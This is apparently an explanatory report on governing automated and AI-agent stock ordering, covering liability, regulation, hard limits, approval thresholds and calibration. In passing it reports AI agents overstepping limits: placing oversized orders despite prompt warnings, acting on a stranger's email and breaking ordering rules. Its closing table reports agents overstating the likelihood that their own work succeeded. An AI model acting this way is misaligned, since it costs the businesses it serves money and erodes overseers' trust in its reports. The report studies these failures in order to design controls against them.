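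If a firm has told its system to order no more than 500 units but the system orders 1,000 through the usual channel, the supplier may be able to enforce the order because it has no way of knowing about the limit. The firm can protect itself by writing into its supply contract that an order above 500 units takes effect only when a named person confirms it. Rules on contracts and mistakes vary by country, so a firm that buys across borders should also agree with each supplier which law governs their contract.

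### How much the software vendor pays

The buyer may try to recover its loss from the software vendor. According to *Agentic AI Liability in Autonomous Supply Chain Decisions*, an article by the American law firm Foley & Lardner, standard contracts leave little room for this because they typically cap the vendor's liability at the fees the buyer paid, often one year's subscription. Suppose the subscription costs $60,000 a year and the unnoticed promotion covered 20 items, each with the same $9,000 surplus, all of which spoiled. The loss is $180,000, so a cap of one year's fees leaves at least $120,000 with the buyer.

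The buyer may not recover even the $60,000. Many contracts exclude consequential damages, which are indirect losses from a breach. Foley & Lardner warns that these waivers may cover excess inventory, expedited freight and lost production. The buyer must also show what caused the loss. In the example, the vendor could argue that its model worked as described and the buyer failed to supply the promotion calendar. The buyer could respond that the software should have flagged a doubled forecast. A contractor who never connected the calendar to the software might share the blame.

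Foley & Lardner advises manufacturers to negotiate higher caps, exceptions to the waivers, access to decision logs and a clear division of responsibility for data. A vendor can reasonably object that it doesn't control its customers' data and that its subscription fee isn't priced to insure their purchases. The contract could assign each loss to the party that controls its cause. The vendor would pay if its software sent an order above an agreed limit or if the stop button failed, and the buyer would pay for losses caused by missing promotion data or wrong stock counts. The parties would still have to agree on what happened, which is one reason to keep a usable audit trail.

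### Internal control over financial reporting

For companies that file annual reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, bad orders and bad stock records can also be an accounting matter. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires management to assess every year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion. These controls should provide reasonable assurance that the accounts are accurate and that the company spends money only as its management has authorised.

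A poor purchase does not by itself breach section 404. If the firm meant to delegate the order, received the 1,000 units and recorded them correctly, its accounts are right even if it has too much stock. It may have to write down the stock later if the goods spoil. Phantom inventory is more directly a reporting problem, because the 900 nonexistent units in the earlier example would overstate the firm's assets by $9,000. A large company could ignore that sum on one item, but the same fault on 5,000 items would total $45 million.

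An auditor who relies on an order limit will want to know who can change it and whether anyone did so during the year. If the ordering agent can change it, the limit is weak evidence that management authorised the spending. Private companies generally fall outside section 404, although their lenders and owners may ask for similar controls.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which usually do not include ordinary stock ordering. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, according to the legal text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A fixed rule, such as a base-stock formula with numbers set by a person, only carries out instructions, so it may not count as AI at all. Learned forecasts and agents fit the definition much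 better, but most AI belongs to the minimal-risk category, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

A system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways. It can be a product, or the safety component of a product, regulated by the safety laws listed in Annex I. It can also have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and workforce management, credit checks, education, biometrics and critical infrastructure, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Annex III does not list deciding how many units of an item to buy.

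A replenishment system is most likely to end up on the list if it also manages people. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes employee monitoring, performance evaluation and task allocation among the uses in Annex III. A system that orders stock and also assigns warehouse shifts according to how fast each worker packs could qualify. So could a dashboard that uses AI to score planners on how often they override the system, even if the firm introduced it to improve oversight. The agent at the Stockholm café ordered bread and hired baristas, and only the hiring resembles a listed use. A business that repurposes a low-risk system for a listed use may also take on the provider's duties, which are heavier than a user's.

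It is less certain whether reordering software could count as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A regulator might argue that software reordering chlorine for a waterworks is a safety component, because phantom inventory could leave the plant without chlorine. But the law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines, which date from May and so predate the amendment, require an AI system for critical infrastructure to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, and exclude optimisation. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026)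 acknowledge that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A waterworks should therefore take legal advice, though a grocer has much less reason for concern.

The amendment postponed the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for products and safety components under Annex I to 2 August 2028. According to Legal 500, these dates are fixed and don't depend on the publication of technical standards. Systems in service before the relevant date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with a separate deadline for those that public authorities use. It is unclear whether replacing an agent's underlying language model counts as a significant change, so a firm that expects to do this every few months would be unwise to rely on the exemption.

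Some of the Act's duties apply whether or not a system is on the high-risk list. Since 2 August 2026, people have had to be told when they are dealing with an AI system, so an agent that negotiates by email with a supplier's sales staff must identify itself as AI unless that is obvious. Firms that use any AI system must also take measures to help their staff understand it. The Act can apply to a company outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU.

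### Is the owner only someone to blame?

Critics can object that naming an owner in the last column of a table doesn't change the order. The software still makes thousands of decisions a day, and the supply manager takes the blame when one goes wrong. Whether this is fair depends on what the owner can actually do.

The first constraint is the time needed to check orders. If the system places 2,000 orders a day and a proper check takes two minutes, a person who did nothing else for eight hours could check 240 orders, or 12% of them. Nobody can therefore answer for all 2,000 in the sense of having examined them. The owner can answer for the limits on orders, the choice of which ones to check and the response when something goes wrong, provided that the firm sets aside working hours for these tasks.

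The owner also needs the right information. If the screen shows, next to the order for 1,000 units, that the usual order is 100, that the forecast has doubled and that yesterday's sales were normal, the mistake is obvious in seconds. And the owner must be free to stop the system without asking permission. Even with that authority, a manager whose bonus depends entirely on full shelves may hesitate to stop it.

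The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a code for developers of general-purpose AI models, whose risks are far larger than those of ordering too much stock. The code separates four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. It also requires developers to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing resources. Applied to replenishment, this would mean that someone other than the supply manager, such as an internal auditor, judges whether the controls work. Under the AI Act, firms using high-risk systems remain subject to specific requirements on competence and training, according to Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026). Both sets of rules show that regulators consider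 it insufficient to make someone responsible without providing the resources to do the job. However, neither set binds an ordinary ordering system or shows that named owners reduce the number of bad orders.

The objection is therefore right about an owner who lacks time, information or the power to stop the system. Responsibility should then pass to whoever withheld them, usually someone more senior, such as the head of supply chain. The objection is weaker when the owner has all three, because that person could have set a tighter bound on S or stopped the order for 1,000 units.

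Even a well-equipped owner shouldn't be blamed for every bad result. With z set at 2, nine-day demand exceeds the target about 2% of the time even when everything works as intended. A manager who is punished for each of those shortages will probably raise z. Raising it to 3 would add 90 units, or $900 of stock, on this item alone, and would protect the manager's record more than the firm's profit.

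## Which limits should software enforce on every order?

The supply manager in the example could have prevented about half of the $9,000 surplus by setting a ceiling on the stock that the firm may hold or have on order. Such a ceiling is a hard limit, which means that software outside the ordering model enforces it whatever the model proposes. It belongs in the ordering system, at the last step before an order leaves the firm, because orders from formulas, learned models and agents all pass through that step. An instruction in a prompt, like the one that warned Claudius against oversized orders, is no substitute. A firm needs several kinds of hard limit because each kind misses some errors.

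### The size of an order

The simplest limit caps the quantity of a single order. It works well against one-time mistakes, such as an agent's order for 6,000 napkins, but less so against persistent errors, because the base-stock rule recalculates the gap between stock and target every morning and can order again.

Suppose the firm caps orders for the item in the example at 300 units, and the forgotten promotion has raised the target to 1,980. On the first morning the inventory position is 980, the gap is 1,000 and the software orders 300. Customers buy 100, so the next morning's position is 1,180 and the gap is 800. The software orders 300 on each of the next three mornings and 200 on the fifth, when it reaches the false target. The firm has bought 1,400 units when it needed 500, which leaves the same surplus of 900 as it would have had without the cap. The cap only delays the surplus, giving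 somebody time to correct the forecast. If they correct it after the first order, the surplus is 200 units, or $2,000.

Some standard software doesn't provide even that. Microsoft's *Replenishment methods and quantity modification* explains that the "Max. order quantity" field in its Dynamics 365 business software splits large orders. With a maximum of 100 and demand of 450, the system creates four orders of 100 and one of 50. A maximum of 300 would turn the order for 1,000 units into four orders on the same day. Microsoft's *Design Details* describes the same behaviour in Business Central, a product for smaller companies. Splitting is useful if goods travel in containers of a fixed size, but a firm that relies on this field for safety has no cap on the total it orders, so whoever sets up the software should test it with an absurdly large order.

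A limit on the rate of change compares today's order or target with recent ones. It suits learned models, whose output can jump after retraining. If the target may rise by no more than 10% a day, it goes from 1,080 to 1,188 on the first morning and the software orders 208 units. The target still reaches 1,980 on the seventh day. The limit does not prevent slow drift, since a target that rises 1% a day passes 1,980 after 61 days without breaking the rule.

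The same comparison can reveal missing orders. If an item has needed about 100 units a day for months and the software suddenly orders none, there may be a real surplus, so forcing a purchase would be unwise. But the software can prompt a shelf count, which would reveal the phantom inventory in the earlier example on the first day.

### A ceiling on the inventory position

A ceiling on the inventory position limits how much successive orders can add up to. If the ceiling is 1,500 units, the software can order only 520 on the first morning. The surplus is then 420 units, or $4,200, and it can't grow however long the forecast stays wrong.

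| Limit in force | First day's order | Largest surplus | Day the surplus peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 900 | 1 |
| 300 units an order | 300 | 900 | 5 |
| Target rises at most 10% a day | 208 | 900 | 7 |
| Position of at most 1,500 | 520 | 420 | 1 |
| 300 units an order and position of at most 1,500 | 300 | 420 | 3 |

The ceiling has to include stock on order. If it covered only stock on the shelf, the 1,500-unit ceiling would never take effect, because the shelf held 280 units on the day of the mistake and 1,180 on the day the surplus arrived.

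The limit also has to be independent of the forecast. Firms often express stock in days of demand, and fifteen days at 100 units a day gives a limit of 1,500. But once the forecast has doubled, that limit rises to 3,000 units, and the false target of 1,980 passes. Storage space, shelf life or the highest sales of the past two years would be a steadier basis.

Business Central has a weaker version, which Microsoft calls the overflow level. When projected inventory exceeds it, the system displays a warning and proposes to reduce or cancel the order. A planner can ignore the proposal, so the overflow level isn't a hard limit.

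### When demand really has doubled

Suppose that customers really do want 200 units a day, so the target of 1,980 is correct and the ceiling of 1,500 is too low. A unit takes about nine days to arrive and sell, so a position of 1,500 supports sales of only 1,500 ÷ 9, or about 167 a day. The shop loses sales of about 33 units a day, a sixth of demand, while the ceiling stays in place. The tills record only the 167 units sold, so a forecasting model that uses those records may underestimate demand.

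When a limit cuts an order, the software must therefore also raise an alert. The alert should show the proposed quantity, the quantity sent, the limit and recent sales. In this example, sales of 100 units yesterday would point to a bad forecast, while sales of 200 would point to a bad limit.

Cutting the order down to the limit isn't always the best response either. An order ten times the usual size suggests a faulty input, so even 300 units would be too many. The software could send the usual 100 and hold the rest until a planner answers. If demand really has doubled, the firm loses about 100 units of sales for each day it waits, because deliveries continue at the old rate for a day longer. If the forecast is wrong, the firm avoids the whole surplus. The software should refuse an order to an unknown supplier, because no reduced quantity makes sense.

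People will need to raise limits before Christmas or a large promotion, and may forget to lower them again. FINRA's *Market Access*, a review of American stockbrokers by the body that supervises them, criticised firms that had no procedures for approving changes to limits in advance, recording the reasons and making temporary changes expire. All three procedures are easy to build into an ordering system.

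### Budgets and approved lists

A spending limit catches errors that a quantity limit misses. If a supplier's price file lists a $10 item at $100, an order for 100 units passes every quantity limit but costs $10,000 instead of $1,000.

The length of the budget period affects how much a mistaken order can spend. The item normally costs $7,000 a week. A weekly budget of $10,000 would let the mistaken order for 1,000 units go out in full on Monday, then block all orders until Sunday. By the following Monday, customer purchases would have reduced the surplus to 300 units, and the new budget would pay for 700 more. A daily limit avoids this. If many items share a budget, one bad order can also use up the money for the others.

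Lists of approved items, suppliers and contract prices are cruder but very effective. The ordering system refuses any order that departs from them, even if an agent placed it because of a stranger's email. The lists don't stop an agent from ordering too much of an approved product.

Software needs a separate check for duplicate orders. A quantity limit won't catch them, because the item's correct orders are all for about 100 units. The software can give each item one order number per day and refuse a second order with the same number. The SEC, the American securities regulator, similarly requires brokers' controls to reject orders that appear to be duplicates.

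These limits do not apply to orders that bypass the ordering system. An agent with an email account can write to a supplier and ask for 1,000 more units. To prevent this, the firm can agree with suppliers that only orders with a number from its ordering system are valid. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists a similar failing among brokers, some of which exempted certain types of order from their checks. In a warehouse, the likely exemptions are rush orders, transfers and orders that planners enter by hand.

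### Errors that many items share

Suppose a firm has 2,000 items that each need an order of $50 a day, and it limits each order line to $1,000. A faulty software update then adds $900 to every order. Each line costs $950 and passes, and the firm over-orders by $1.8 million in a day.

A limit on the daily total would catch this. The normal total is $100,000. If the software stops at $200,000, it will already have sent 210 of the faulty orders, with an excess of $189,000. If it adds up the whole day's orders before sending any, the excess is zero.

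Totals can also reveal errors too small to see on any one line. Suppose a firm orders 2,000 items a day, and each item's daily order has a standard deviation of $15. If the items vary independently, their ups and downs mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the total is 15 × √2,000, or about $671. An error that adds just $3 to every order raises the total by $6,000, or about nine standard deviations. Real sales do not vary independently, since weather and paydays affect many items at once, so a firm should set the limit from its own history of daily totals.

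Software should enforce a limit for each category as well as for the whole firm, because a firm-wide limit can miss smaller errors. If the faulty update affects only 100 items, it adds $90,000, and the day's total of $190,000 stays within the firm-wide limit. A separate limit for that category would catch the error, because the category's orders would have jumped from $5,000 to $95,000. The American rule on brokers' market access, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), similarly requires thresholds for each customer and for the firm as a whole, with finer ones by sector or security where appropriate.

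A trading error at Citigroup's London business in 2022 shows the risk of having no hard limit on an order's total value. A trader who meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million entered one worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, describes a $2 billion limit on each stock in the basket but no hard block on the basket's total value, although the bank's New York desk had one. According to the FCA, which regulates conduct in British financial markets, the controls blocked $255 billion of the order but passed $189 billion to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the error, about 15 minutes after entering the order.

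A typing error caused the incident, but an ordering model could make an error that the same controls would miss. The basket was more than 7,000 times its intended value, and the software should have rejected all of it instead of blocking only the worst parts. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 711 alerts, made up of 65 hard blocks and the rest soft blocks, which a trader could override. These warnings didn't help much, because the window showed only 18 at a time and the trader could dismiss the soft ones without reading them all.

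### Automatic stops

A limit rejects or reduces an order and lets the system continue to the next one, whereas an automatic stop halts all ordering when a total shows that something is badly wrong.

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, had no such limit in August 2012. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders for customer requests that Knight had already filled. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

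Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. Senior staff saw the positions growing, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. Some of Knight's other position limits left out outstanding orders, which is the same mistake as leaving stock on order out of the inventory position. A shop that orders once a day has hours rather than minutes to react, so the danger is less urgent, but it still can't rely on someone watching a screen to enforce a limit.

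Spending is the obvious trigger, but the number of limits reached in one day is also useful. If each item's cap is three standard deviations above its usual order, and orders are independent and normally distributed, about three of 2,000 items will hit their caps by chance. Twenty in a day suggest a common cause. A sudden rise in the number of items with no order should also be a trigger, as should a missing sales file, which forecasting software might treat as a day with no sales.

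The stop should cover the smallest group of items that contains the fault, since halting orders for all 2,000 because of one category would risk running out of the others. It should run on separate software, so that whatever breaks the ordering model doesn't also break the stop. Once triggered, it should stay in force until a person restarts the system, while the fallback policy places orders.

### How errors grow along a supply chain

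An ordering error can also spread to other firms. Suppose demand for the item rises from 100 to 110 units a day and the shop updates its forecast at once. Its target rises by 9 × 10 = 90 units, so it orders 110 + 90 = 200. If the supplier uses the same rule and takes this order as its new forecast, its target rises by 900 and it orders 1,100 from the factory, so a 10% rise in demand has multiplied the factory's order by 11. The next day the shop orders 110, and the supplier has far too much stock and orders nothing.

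This growth in the variability of orders from one firm to the next is the bullwhip effect. A smoother forecast reduces it without removing it. Suppose each firm gives a weight λ to the latest order it received and the rest to its previous forecast, and sets its target at θ days of forecast demand. Then the variance of orders grows at each firm by the factor

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² ÷ (2 − λ)

In the example θ is 9. Even if λ is only 0.1, Γ is about 3.65. After four firms the variance has grown at least 178-fold and the standard deviation about 13-fold, so customer demand that varies by 30 units a day produces factory orders that vary by about 400. The formula is simplified in that it assumes fixed delays and allows negative orders.

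People make the effect worse. In the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory, and each decides weekly how much beer to order from the next. Only the retailer sees customer demand, and deliveries take weeks. Players "panic, they hoard, they overreact", in the words of *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026). Croson and Donohue found in 2006 that letting players see one another's inventory reduced but did not eliminate the swings, according to the summary in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025).

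### Language models play the Beer Game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, replaced all four players in the beer game with language models. Holding a case of beer cost $0.50 a week, and owing one to a customer cost $1. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times with the same demand and instructions to see whether the agents would make the same decisions each time.

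The agents had lower average costs than student teams at Georgia Tech, which averaged $3,207 over 20 weeks. Average costs were 77% lower with the small open model Qwen-3 4B unaided, 80% lower with Qwen in its best set-up, and 33% lower with GPT-5 mini unaided. However, a few disastrous teams account for much of the students' average. The median of the 11 teams counted was $1,735, less than GPT-5 mini's $2,142, and the best team's $695.50 was slightly below the unaided Qwen model's $728. The researchers cite earlier work in which students played about as well as professionals, but they still compared the agents with human players rather than with a base-stock formula, which would not vary between identical runs.

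The agents varied widely. The table shows results for 25-week games. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of cost divided by the average cost.

| Set-up | Average cost | Coefficient of variation | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick, unaided | $4,026 | 52% | $8,912 |
| GPT-5 mini, unaided | $3,927 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Qwen-3 4B, unaided | $1,585 | 26% | $2,847 |
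| Qwen-3 4B with a budget cap | about $1,240 | 12% | about $1,570 |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on all players' costs | $952 | 13% | $1,353 |

With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders varied little between runs, but the variation increased at each stage from wholesaler to distributor to factory, and it grew as the weeks passed. Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip. It persisted when they held customer demand at four cases a week, so the agents' own decisions must have caused it. In their mathematical model, the factor Γ multiplies random variation in an agent's decisions just as it multiplies variation in demand.

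The researchers then tried majority voting, drawing either 10 or 100 answers from the model for each order and using the most common one. The instability remained. They attribute it to poor ordering habits, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting stock on order, which extra samples repeat. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model with consistently bad habits would make the same bad order in every run. Some randomness must have survived the vote, and by their own analysis even a little randomness grows as orders move up the supply chain.

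A hard limit on spending worked better. For Qwen-3 4B, it cut average cost by about 22% and the cost of the worst run by 45%, and lowered the coefficient of variation from 26% to 12%. In the 20-week games, it lowered costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for Qwen. The paper's text and appendix name different versions of Qwen for those shorter games, so the contrast is hard to interpret. Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than 25% of cases, which is a good reason to enforce such rules outside the model.

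The researchers set the cap at twice the total customer demand for the game, which they knew in advance. A real firm would have to use a forecast, and in the running example, a cap based on the forecast would have doubled along with the error. The researchers acknowledge that a loose cap gives little protection and a tight one prevents a proper response to real changes in demand.

Further training produced the lowest costs. The researchers had Qwen play many simulated games and reinforced the decisions that led to lower costs than comparable ones. When all four players trained one shared model, average cost fell by 40%. When each player trained a separate model only on its own costs, the results were worse than with no training. Independent companies seldom share their costs, so few supply chains could train a shared model this way. A spending cap doesn't require companies to share costs,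 and it made Qwen's results about as consistent as the shared training did.

Telling every agent the current customer demand lowered costs, but adding inventory positions or stock on order brought little benefit and often made the swings worse, unlike in Croson and Donohue's experiment with people. All these results come from a simple game and from models that are small or no longer current. A stronger model may be steadier, but a firm should check by running it repeatedly on identical data before trusting a good average result.

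### Leaving the quantity to a solver

Another way to reduce the instability is to take the calculation away from the language model. In *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026) designed a system in which one agent asks a shop owner about matters such as delivery times and the cost of running out of stock, and records the answers in a table. A solver (conventional optimisation software) computes the ordering policy from the table, and another agent explains the policy.

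In simulated tests, this arrangement cost 32.1% less than having GPT-4o, a model from 2024, decide how much to order. GPT-4o showed no statistically significant improvement when given the correct value for every input, so its weakness was in the calculation rather than in gathering the facts. The shop owners were also simulated, by a model trained on hundreds of real conversations. The gap may be smaller today because newer models calculate better. A more lasting advantage is that a deterministic solver gives the same order whenever it receives the same inputs.

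This design also gives a wrong order whenever the inputs are wrong, as the base-stock formula did after the promotion. A firm that uses it should therefore limit the inputs as well as the orders. If the software had refused any forecast above 130 units a day without a planner's confirmation, the target could not have exceeded 9 × 130 + 180 = 1,350 units, and the surplus would have been 270 units instead of 900. Duan and colleagues have their agent fill in a table that also includes the maximum order and the maximum inventory. The solver can use values that an agent collects in conversation, but the ordering system needs its own copy of both limits, which the agent cannot change.

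## When should an order wait for a person?

Hard limits stop orders that are almost certainly wrong, but many mistaken orders are too small to reach them. In the example, an order for 400 units brings the inventory position to 1,380, which stays below the ceiling of 1,500, although the item normally needs only 100. A planner reviewing the order might catch the mistake, but the planner's time and the delay both cost money. An approval threshold is the level above which an order waits for a person, and a firm can calculate it from these costs.

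### What a review is worth

Let p be the probability that an order is wrong, L the loss that the firm avoids if someone catches it, and d the chance that the reviewer does catch it. The review then saves p × d × L on average. It costs c in the reviewer's time and w in delay. Reviewers also sometimes cut or reject a good order. If they do this with probability f and each such mistake does harm h, it adds an average cost of (1 − p) × f × h. Review pays when

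p × d × L > c + w + (1 − p) × f × h

Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p = (c + w + f × h) ÷ (d × L + f × h)

Suppose L = $500, d = 0.6, c = $4, w = $1, f = 0.05 and h = $30. The break-even p is then 6.50 ÷ 301.50, or about 2.2%. If an order has a 3% chance of being wrong, a review saves $9.00 on average and costs about $6.46, so the order should wait. At 1%, a review saves only $3.00 for about the same cost, so the order should go out without one.

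| Change to the illustrative numbers | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| None | 2.2% |
| Reviewer catches 30% of errors instead of 60% | 4.3% |
| Reviewer catches 5% of errors | 24.5% |
| Perishable goods: loss rises to $1,000 | 1.1% |
| Perishable goods: loss rises to $1,000 and delay costs $20 | 4.2% |

Perishable goods give a firm reason to review more orders, because a surplus spoils, but also reason to review fewer, because a late delivery of bread may mean a day without bread. For the mistaken order for 1,000 units, L is $9,000 if the 900 surplus units spoil, and review is worth its cost at any p above about 0.1%. If the units keep and someone corrects the forecast the next morning, holding the surplus until it sells costs only about $22, at a holding cost of 20% a year, and the break-even p rises to 44%. An order ten times the usual size may well be wrong more often than that, so it is still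 worth reviewing, but a firm that sells tinned food can leave many smaller surpluses alone.

The value of d is the hardest to know, and it may depend on the threshold. With a break-even p of 2.2%, a reviewer may see dozens of correct orders for every wrong one and start approving them by habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a coding session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was promoting an automated alternative, and the testers were reviewing shell commands rather than stock orders. But if planners tire similarly, every extra order in the queue makes the other reviews less valuable, and the firm should hold fewer orders than a fixed d of 0.6 would suggest.

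### Why order value is a poor guide

Many firms hold every order above a certain value for approval, because the rule is simple and fits the way they control budgets. But an order's value only limits how much the firm can lose on it, and is a poor guide to whether the order is wrong.

Suppose one item sells 5,000 units a day at a cost of $10 each, so its daily order is worth $50,000. The order is wrong one time in a thousand, and an error costs $500 because any surplus sells within a day or so. With d at 0.6, a review saves an average of 30 cents. Another item sells two units a week, and the software orders 100, nearly a year's supply, for $1,000. If there is an even chance that 90 of those units will never sell, a review saves an average of $270. A threshold of $5,000 would hold the first item's order every day but let the second item's order through.

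### Better signals

A planner usually learns more by comparing the order with a simple baseline, such as the base-stock formula with demand set to last year's average. The forgotten promotion would barely have moved that average, so the formula would have given about 100 units when the system proposed 1,000. The Arizona Department of Health Services applies this kind of rule to clinics that order vaccines. If an order differs from the recommended quantity by more than a set percentage, the local health authority must approve it.

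The permitted range has to allow for ordinary variation. The item's daily orders have a standard deviation of 30, so if they are normally distributed, a range of 50 to 150 units would flag almost one correct order in ten. For 2,000 similar items, that is about 190 false alarms a day, compared with about five for a range of 10 to 190 units.

A large departure from the conventional formula doesn't always mean that the system is wrong. *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, a 2026 study that tested language models on ordering problems, describes a case in which the formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on their way. An agent running on Google's Gemini detected that several shipments had never arrived, reduced the count to 390 and ordered 210 units. The researchers chose this single example to show what such models can do. A planner could settle a disagreement like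 this by calling the supplier.

Novelty matters because a new item has no sales history from which to estimate p, and a new supplier has no delivery record. Poor data raises p even when the order looks normal. Warning signs include a missing sales file, a negative stock balance and a shelf that nobody has counted for months. The cost of reversal affects L. If the supplier allows free cancellation until the evening, a later check can still catch an error, so an immediate review saves less.

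Commercial software already combines several of these signals. Oracle's *IPOCS-Lifecycle Allocation and Replenishment Exceptions & Alerts* describes three settings: a person approves every order, the system approves every order, or the system approves only orders without a critical alert. Alerts can cover future promotions, new and recently launched items, surpluses and shortages. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a similar choice between automatic approval and manual review in its supply chain product. Firms can therefore buy these controls, but the documentation gives no evidence of how many bad orders they catch.

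### Calibration

A forecasting model or an agent can also estimate its own uncertainty. The estimate is calibrated if it matches results over many cases, so that about 95% of the orders rated 95% likely to be right are right. A firm could put a calibrated estimate directly into the formula as 1 − p.

To help a firm choose which orders to hold, a system's estimates must be calibrated and must also rank risky orders above safe ones. If 2% of all orders are wrong and the system gives every order a 2% chance of being wrong, it is perfectly calibrated but can't separate good orders from bad ones. Another system may rank orders well but greatly underestimate the risk of each one. The firm can correct this by comparing the system's estimates with past results. If 30 of 200 orders that the system rated 95% safe turned out to be wrong, the firm should use a p of 15% instead of 5% for the next such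 order.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to almost any forecast. The firm sets aside, say, 99 past days that the forecasting model was not trained on and measures how far the forecast missed on each. It sorts the misses by size and takes the 90th smallest. If that miss is 49 units and tomorrow's forecast is 100, the method predicts demand between 51 and 149 units.

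The guarantee comes from ranking tomorrow's miss by size with the 99 old ones, making 100 in all. If tomorrow is no different in kind from the old days, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the forecast is bad or demand doesn't follow a normal distribution, though a bad forecast produces a wide range.

The key assumption, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the days, including tomorrow, would not change the probabilities. The guarantee also holds only on average. If a tenth of days have promotions, the range could contain demand on 95% of ordinary days and 45% of promotion days and still reach 90% overall. In this basic version, the range is equally wide every day, so its width can't show which orders are risky. Versions that adjust the width to each item's variability are more useful for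 deciding which orders need approval.

The assumption fails when demand shifts. After the promotion in the example, the forecast is 200 units, with a range of 151 to 249, but customers have gone back to buying about 100. The range now contains actual demand on fewer than one day in twenty, although the software still labels it a 90% range.

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) tested models on supply chain records from the COVID-19 pandemic. In eight tasks, the models predicted details of an order, such as its payment terms, by giving a set of options that should include the right one 90% of the time. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, calibrated them on the next six months and tested them on later records. The sets contained the right answer from 12% of the time on the worst task to 99.9% on the best. Standard tests detected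 changes in the data on all eight tasks, so they could not show which ones would fail. On the worst tasks, the sets shrank as they became less accurate, so a firm that held only uncertain cases for review would have let the errors through. The tasks involved categories, so the percentages don't carry over to order quantities.

In calmer conditions the method can work even though sales data is never perfectly exchangeable. In *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, Sabashvili (2026) tested seven versions on more than 3,000 series of monthly sales, and four reached the 90% target. A version that calibrates separately for each number of months ahead best balanced reliability with narrow ranges. Conventional ranges based on the normal distribution also reached the target, so a firm whose conventional ranges already work may gain little from switching.

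One method for coping with shifts gives more weight to past cases that resemble current ones, but *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that this requires an estimate of how the mix of inputs has changed. The method also assumes that the same inputs still lead to the same demand. Another method widens the range after each miss. In Lee's tests this restored much of the lost coverage, but on one task its prediction sets grew to include at least 74% of 459 possible answers, which would give a planner almost no help.

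Firms can also use the method to set order quantities directly. *A Conformal Approach to Feature-based Newsvendor under Model Misspecification* (Cao, 2024) applies it to the newsvendor problem, in which a shop must place a single order before it knows demand. In the best case on real data, the method reduced losses by 47.3%.

Earlier decisions can also spoil the data a firm uses for calibration. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a chain of stock levels in which each level determines which demand scenarios remain relevant to the next. If the same cases both set one level and help to calibrate the next, the guarantee can fail. Setting aside fresh cases for every stage restored it. In a simulated three-stage supply chain, demand then stayed within all the limits 81.98% of the time, against a target of 81.82%. Approval thresholds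 carry a similar risk, because a firm that recalibrates only on orders its last threshold let through never learns from the ones it held. It should keep a random sample of all orders for recalibration.

### How reliable is an agent's stated confidence?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that firms should not take an agent's stated confidence at face value. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked language models to estimate quantities and give ranges that they were 99% sure contained the answer. On average, the ranges contained it only 65% of the time. A conformal adjustment raised this to 99%, so a firm with enough past answers may be able to correct the figures without changing the model.

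Agents are also overconfident about longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and each then estimated the chance that its work was correct.

| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
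| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

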